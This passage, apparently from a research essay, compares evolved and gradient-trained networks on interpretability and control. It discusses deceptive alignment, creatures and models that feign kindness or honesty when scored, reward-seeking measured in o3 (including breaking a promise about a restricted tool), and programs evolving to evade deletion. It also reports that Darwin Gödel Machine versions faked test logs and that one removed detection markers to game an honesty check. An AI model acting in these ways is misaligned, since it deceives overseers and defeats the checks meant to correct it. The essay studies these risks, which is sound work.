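Their earlier study had found no difference between the two methods for pairs of neurons, so they measured the information transferred from groups of 1 to 15 neurons to a single target. The total rose faster with group size in the evolved networks. The amount per neuron peaked at groups of three in the evolved networks and at groups of two in the gradient-trained ones. By "more focused" they mean that each neuron in an evolved group carries more information, which does not obviously help a person trying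 to understand the network. Each target has 15 possible source neurons, so there are 105 pairs to check but 455 groups of three.

They also tested robustness by adding random noise to the weights between a group and its target, and the evolved networks lost less performance. Mutation may well explain this too, since parents that still work with altered weights leave more working offspring. But a finished network's weights usually stay fixed, so this result is not evidence that evolved networks cope better with unfamiliar situations.

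The transfer entropy of a connection, a measure of information flow, was unrelated to the connection's importance, defined as how much performance fell when noise disturbed it. This was true for both training methods and every group size. A map of information flow would therefore not have helped a researcher find the connections that matter.

### Doubts about the measure

Transfer entropy can also mismeasure the information flow itself. Christoph Adami, Hintze's co-author, had examined these failures in an earlier paper, *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019). The XOR gate is the worst case. Its output is on when exactly one input is on, so if both inputs are coin tosses, knowing one leaves the output at fifty-fifty. The transfer entropy from each input is therefore zero, although the two together determine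 the output.

An AND gate causes a smaller error. Its output is on a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. If the first input is off, the output is off, and if the first input is on, the output is equally likely to be on or off. Knowing the first input therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average and removes 0.31. The second input also removes 0.31, and the sum of 0.62 is 0.19 bits short of the full 0.81.

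Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested transfer entropy on evolved Markov Brains whose real connections they could work out from the gates. In brains that located sounds, they counted any value above zero as a sign of a connection. This identified an average of 21.5 real connections per brain, along with 34.4 that did not exist. In motion detectors, the averages were 13.1 real connections and 15.2 false ones. They had recorded every neuron, without noise, for every possible input, which is far better data than a neuroscientist can expect to get.

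Hintze and Adami partly answer this objection by using groups, because a group that contains both inputs of an XOR gate reveals their joint effect. They also think XOR is hard to build in the kind of network they used. But the task has only 24 input sequences of four steps each, so the joint state of a large group, such as a dozen neurons, will often identify the exact moment in the task, and almost any such group will then predict the target well. The errors in the 2019 study also varied from task to task. If they also vary with the training method, they could account for some of the difference between evolved and gradient-trained networks. The robustness result is the firmer of the two findings because it doesn't depend on transfer entropy.

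Some outside evidence supports the idea that the method shapes the solution. *Task success in trained spiking neural network models* concerns networks whose neurons send brief pulses, as biological ones do. When researchers first trained these networks with gradients, the connections within the recurrent layer stayed the same, and the networks learned only how to read out its activity. In a related study, evolution did change those connections. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

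### The same tools on gradient-trained networks

Hintze has more recently studied networks trained by gradient descent. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) trained small networks with 12 recurrent neurons to remember three facts, such as a block's direction, size and brightness, and report them after a delay. They wanted to find which neurons held each fact.

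To rank the 12 neurons, the researchers started with all of them, calculated how much of the relevant information would remain without each one, and dropped the neuron that contributed least. They repeated this until one neuron remained, which took 77 calculations rather than the 4,096 needed to check every possible subset. The ranking held up in a knockout test, where setting the top neurons for one fact to zero made the network lose that fact more than the other two.

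Every type of network again spread the facts over several neurons. In plain recurrent networks trained to answer after a fixed delay, the information also moved from neuron to neuron between steps, which makes it harder to follow. When the delay varied during training, the information mostly stayed in place. A developer's choice of training conditions can therefore affect how easy a network is to understand, even if the method stays the same. Hintze, Najam and Schossau conclude that neural networks are "not mere black boxes", though they expect that scaling the method to extremely large networks could be a problem.

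### From sixteen neurons to modern models

Together, these experiments count against the claim that evolution itself makes a network more opaque. Wiring, spare parts and training conditions all affected how hard a network was to understand, and a researcher can change each of them. But the networks were tiny, with about 30 neurons at most, and some of the methods depend on that small size. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami could work from a complete logic table, with 65,536 rows, for a brain of 16 neurons, but each extra neuron doubles the number of rows.

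Two teams that study large gradient-trained models have moved away from seeking complete descriptions of them. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work inside, long aimed to break them down into understandable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team would shift towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, because a complete account had proved difficult and the practical need was growing. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier.

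Partial understanding has still been useful. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. These tools work on a network's activity, however its weights were set, so researchers could try them on an evolved network of the same design. They would be less useful on a very large Markov Brain, whose logic gates would need different tools. Hintze chose evolution partly to avoid waiting for a theory of how brains work, but anyone who evolved a network as large as a modern language model would still lack such a theory when trying to explain it.

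## Control over what evolved and gradient-trained AI pursues

People who cannot explain a large evolved network might still control it by deciding which networks reproduce. Hintze hopes to use this selection to favor machines that are kind, honest and empathetic. He discusses the idea only briefly in his 2017 essay, which Scientific American reprinted, and doesn't explain how a fitness function would measure kindness.

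### Real and feigned kindness

A fitness function can only score what a creature does. Suppose a creature meets ten others in need of help, but the function gives a point for helping in only eight of those meetings. A kind creature that helps all ten and a feigning creature that helps only in the eight scored meetings both get 8 points, so selection favours neither.

If helping uses energy, selection favours the feigning creature. If each act of help lowers the score by 0.1, the kind creature ends up with 7.0 points and the feigning one with 7.2. If creatures leave copies in proportion to their scores, the ratio of feigning to kind creatures grows by about 2.9% per generation. Feigning creatures will then go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 330 generations, well within a typical run.

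This example is somewhat unfair to Hintze, because a feigning creature needs some way to tell which meetings are scored. If the program picks the two unscored meetings at random and creatures can't tell which they are, only a creature that always helps can be sure of all 8 points. Always helping also takes less circuitry than helping selectively. So breeding for kindness could work quite well with creatures too simple to recognise when they are being scored, but it becomes harder to trust as they get cleverer. Even fairly simple creatures may be able to recognise this, since Ofria's organisms recognised their test from a single clue.

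Gradient descent has the same limitation. If a kind network and one that feigns kindness both give perfect answers on every training example, the slope of the error is zero for both, so training does not push the feigning network towards kindness.

### Aims that nobody specified

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a system with aims of its own. Planning helps with difficult tasks, so training may produce a network that plans, meaning that it searches for actions that serve some aim. Training affects this aim only through the network's behaviour, so the result could be any aim that leads to good behaviour on the training examples, including one that leads to quite different behaviour elsewhere.

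Their example was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but the people it produced mostly want things like food, sex and status. Those wants used to lead to children fairly reliably, but with contraception they often don't. Hubinger and colleagues added a more worrying possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. A system that understood it was in training, and cared about what happened afterwards, might behave as its designers wished until they released it. Their argument was theoretical, and in 2019 they had no clear example of deceptive alignment in a real system.

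Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that biological evolution is a poor model of gradient descent. Evolution shaped the genome, which contains a rough plan for the brain, its learning rules and its innate rewards, but it did not set the connections in anyone's adult brain. Each person's wants developed over a lifetime of learning. Gradient descent adjusts the same network that acts, so it can correct a bad tendency directly and repeatedly. Pope thinks learning within one lifetime is the better comparison, and he considers the mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people want very weak evidence about AI.

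His objection applies to Hintze's simplest creatures too. The genome of a basic Markov Brain specifies every gate, and the brain doesn't learn during its life, so selection acts on the behaviour of a finished brain. In that respect, this selection is more like gradient descent than human evolution.

However, Leigh Sheneman and Hintze reported in 2017 that they had evolved Markov Brains with gates that learn during a creature's life, using feedback that the brain generates itself. The comparison with humans fits these brains much better, because evolution shapes the source of the feedback and the feedback then shapes the behaviour. The researcher controls what the brain learns only through the evolution of that source. A general intelligence would presumably have to learn during its life, so Hubinger's argument is a bigger problem for the machines Hintze hopes to evolve than for most of those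 he has evolved so far.

### Traits that spread without a reward

Pope's objection concerns what each process adjusts. The arithmetic of selection carries over from one to the other more easily, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found when they studied language models in reinforcement learning. They treated a model's possible responses as a population in which training makes some responses more common and others rarer. When they derived how the average level of a trait changes, they got the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970:

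change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The first term is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more common. The second term measures changes in a response's own trait score, and it is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text alone.

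For example, suppose a model answers questions that come with a hint from the user. At first, 40% of its responses are right and follow the hint, 10% are right and ignore it, 20% are wrong and follow it, and 30% are wrong and ignore it. One training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share of responses that follow the hint rises from 60% to 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 64%. This rise of 0.04 equals the covariance between the multiplier and following the hint. Following hints becomes more common even though the reward depends only on correctness, an effect Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

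They tested it on a small language model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints attached. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and trained the model for 100 steps in each run. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation, and the equation closely matched the change.

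The close fit is less impressive than it sounds. The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any process that makes some responses more common and others rarer. Soubki and colleagues also calculated ω from the model after each step, so they were accounting for changes that had already happened. A hint that is right half the time helps a model that is bad at arithmetic, so following hints probably helped to earn the reward rather than merely accompanying it.

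The result is still a warning for anyone who breeds simulated creatures for kindness. If the kind creatures also happen to be timid, or to obey anyone who gives an order, those traits will spread as well, and a researcher who measures only kindness won't notice.

### Models that work for the grader

The gradient-trained counterpart of the feigning creature is a model that does whatever it believes will earn reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to measure how far reinforcement learning produces such models. They used invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks to train beliefs about what the grader rewards into a model, because models may not believe claims in a prompt.

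The experiment used two copies of the same model. One learned that its grader, the program or model that scores its answers, prefers one style of code, while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The second copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy uses the first style minus the rate at which the second copy does. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The experiment compared two opposed copies because a single belief could change behaviour for a simpler reason, such as making one coding style more prominent.

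Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed near zero.

They also tested honesty. In one scenario, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy believed the grader rewarded finishing at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's. This is close to the problem with breeding honest machines, because a model like this would look honest as long as it believed honesty was rewarded.

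The measure seems to detect what it should. When Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat for reward, the gap on one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not replicate the main finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking in every model.

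Variety in training may be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader will reward helps on every task, whereas a habit suited to one kind of task earns reward only on that kind. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

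If the prediction is right and carries over to evolution, Hintze faces a dilemma, because the variety that keeps creatures from depending on a simulation's quirks would also favour creatures that work out what the fitness function rewards, once they are capable of it. Nobody appears to have tested this on evolved networks.

Reward may also be too narrow a category. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses a term from evolution for a wider group of motivations close to reward-seeking, and warns that they carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. Another AI might care more about whether its developers keep and deploy it, and could behave differently when those two aims conflict.

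### Breeders and ecosystems

In all these cases people run the selection, even if they don't always get what they wanted from it. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish such "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the fitness criteria and control which systems reproduce, from more dangerous "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment and whatever manages to copy itself becomes more common.

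Hintze is a breeder. He chooses the task and the score, and his creatures cannot reproduce unless his program copies them.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network. The agents had no task or reward. They lived, reproduced with mutations and died. Foraging by sight and preying on other agents both evolved, and some behaviours appeared only when the world and the population were large enough. Predation evolved because it helped agents survive, without anyone selecting for it.

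Müller and colleagues worry that a breeder scenario can turn into an ecosystem, because imperfect control selects for systems that escape it. For example, if a million programs each make two copies per round and a control system deletes half of all copies, the total stays level. If one program has a variation that makes its copies slightly harder to find, so that only 40% are deleted, its line grows by a factor of 1.2 per round on average. Unless the line dies out early by chance, it will match the original million after about 76 rounds. This can happen without any program having a goal of escaping. Ofria's experiment was similar, since his test removed the fast copiers it could detect and left the ones it couldn't.

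This evolution could also be much faster than biological evolution. According to a release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, evolvable AI could pass on traits it acquired during use and improve itself by design instead of waiting for a helpful random mutation. An AI could also find and add code for an ability it lacks, which Stuff, a technology site, compares to bacteria picking up genes from one another. Müller and colleagues therefore want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". That standard is demanding, but it follows from their argument, because selection would favor systems that exploit any gap in the control.

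The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are less alarmed. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism evolves only under specific conditions, but they think AI development is closer to domestication. People decide which systems to keep and can select for traits such as docility and obedience. Even a competitive market needn't favour selfish machines if customers want helpful ones. The blogger prior probability, in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, contrasts the PNAS paper with Boudry's reply in the same journal that July, "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat".

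The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Müller and colleagues accept that catastrophe is less likely under breeder-like control, and Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could be very dangerous if it reproduced and competed without human supervision. They disagree mainly about how firmly people control AI and how long that control will last, though Boudry concedes with "not yet" that it may not last.

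A shorter essay, also called *The Selfish Machine*, asks why an AI that natural selection did not shape would want to dominate anyone. This is somewhat reassuring about gradient-trained AI, but less so about Hintze's, which selection does shape. Hintze can still reply that his creatures are domesticated, and he is right about their reproduction, but domestication doesn't determine what they pursue. Dog breeders also select on behaviour, which is much easier because dogs don't know they are being bred.

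### Clune on AI that produces AI

Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the collection of surprises from digital evolution, wants much the same thing as Hintze but fears it more. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would produce general intelligence on its own by learning the network's architecture, its learning rules and the environments it trains in. In what he calls the manual approach, researchers instead invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then try to fit them together. He thinks his approach is more likely to produce general intelligence first, although he is very unsure.

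Clune also calls this approach more dangerous than building AI piece by piece, for three main reasons. First, it is by definition meant to start a runaway process that produces something smarter than people. Progress might come suddenly, when someone combines the right ingredients with enough computing power, and that person might realise only afterwards. Second, researchers would have less control over the AI's values. If they copied the competition found in nature, they might get violence, jealousy and deception, because those traits help creatures survive there. They might do this without realising what their incentives encouraged, or do it knowingly because it seemed faster. Third, the resulting AI would probably be harder to understand. Clune is less sure of this reason, since neural networks built by hand may become so hard to understand that the difference stops mattering.

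Hintze distrusts assembly from parts, whereas Clune thinks that people who build something piece by piece at least learn what each piece is for. Both have a point, but the manual approach in Clune's comparison no longer describes the main alternative to evolution well. Developers of large language models train one large network on a great deal of data instead of designing a module for each mental ability, so they have given up much of the control that made the manual approach look safer.

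Clune also insists that his proposal is not an "evolutionary approach", since either evolution or gradient methods could run the outer process. The dangers he describes come from automating the design of a mind, and they would remain if gradient descent were used throughout. He published the proposal despite these dangers because he expected society to pursue the fastest route and thought it should know the risks beforehand.

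Two systems from 2025 combine evolution with gradient training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs, scores them automatically and selects among them. Gemini, a gradient-trained language model, supplies the mutations by reading promising programs and proposing changes. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's own training time by about 1% by speeding up part of the training software. People still chose the problems and how to score the programs, so this is breeding, but with far better mutations than chance provides.

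The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune developed with Jenny Zhang and others, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It tests each new version on coding tasks and keeps an archive of working versions as parents for later ones. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% while its language model stayed the same. Gradient descent had set the model's weights, and evolution changed the tools and instructions around it, so what such an agent pursues comes from both processes.

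Its developers also ran a small experiment in breeding for honesty. Some versions claimed to have run tests that they had never run, and even produced fake logs. The developers added a score that penalised this, which relied on special markers in the logs. One version removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score while still making things up. The developers caught it because the archive holds every version's code, which a person can read. A Markov Brain's genome is also easy to store and compare with its parent's, but a changed byte doesn't show whether the creature has become more honest.
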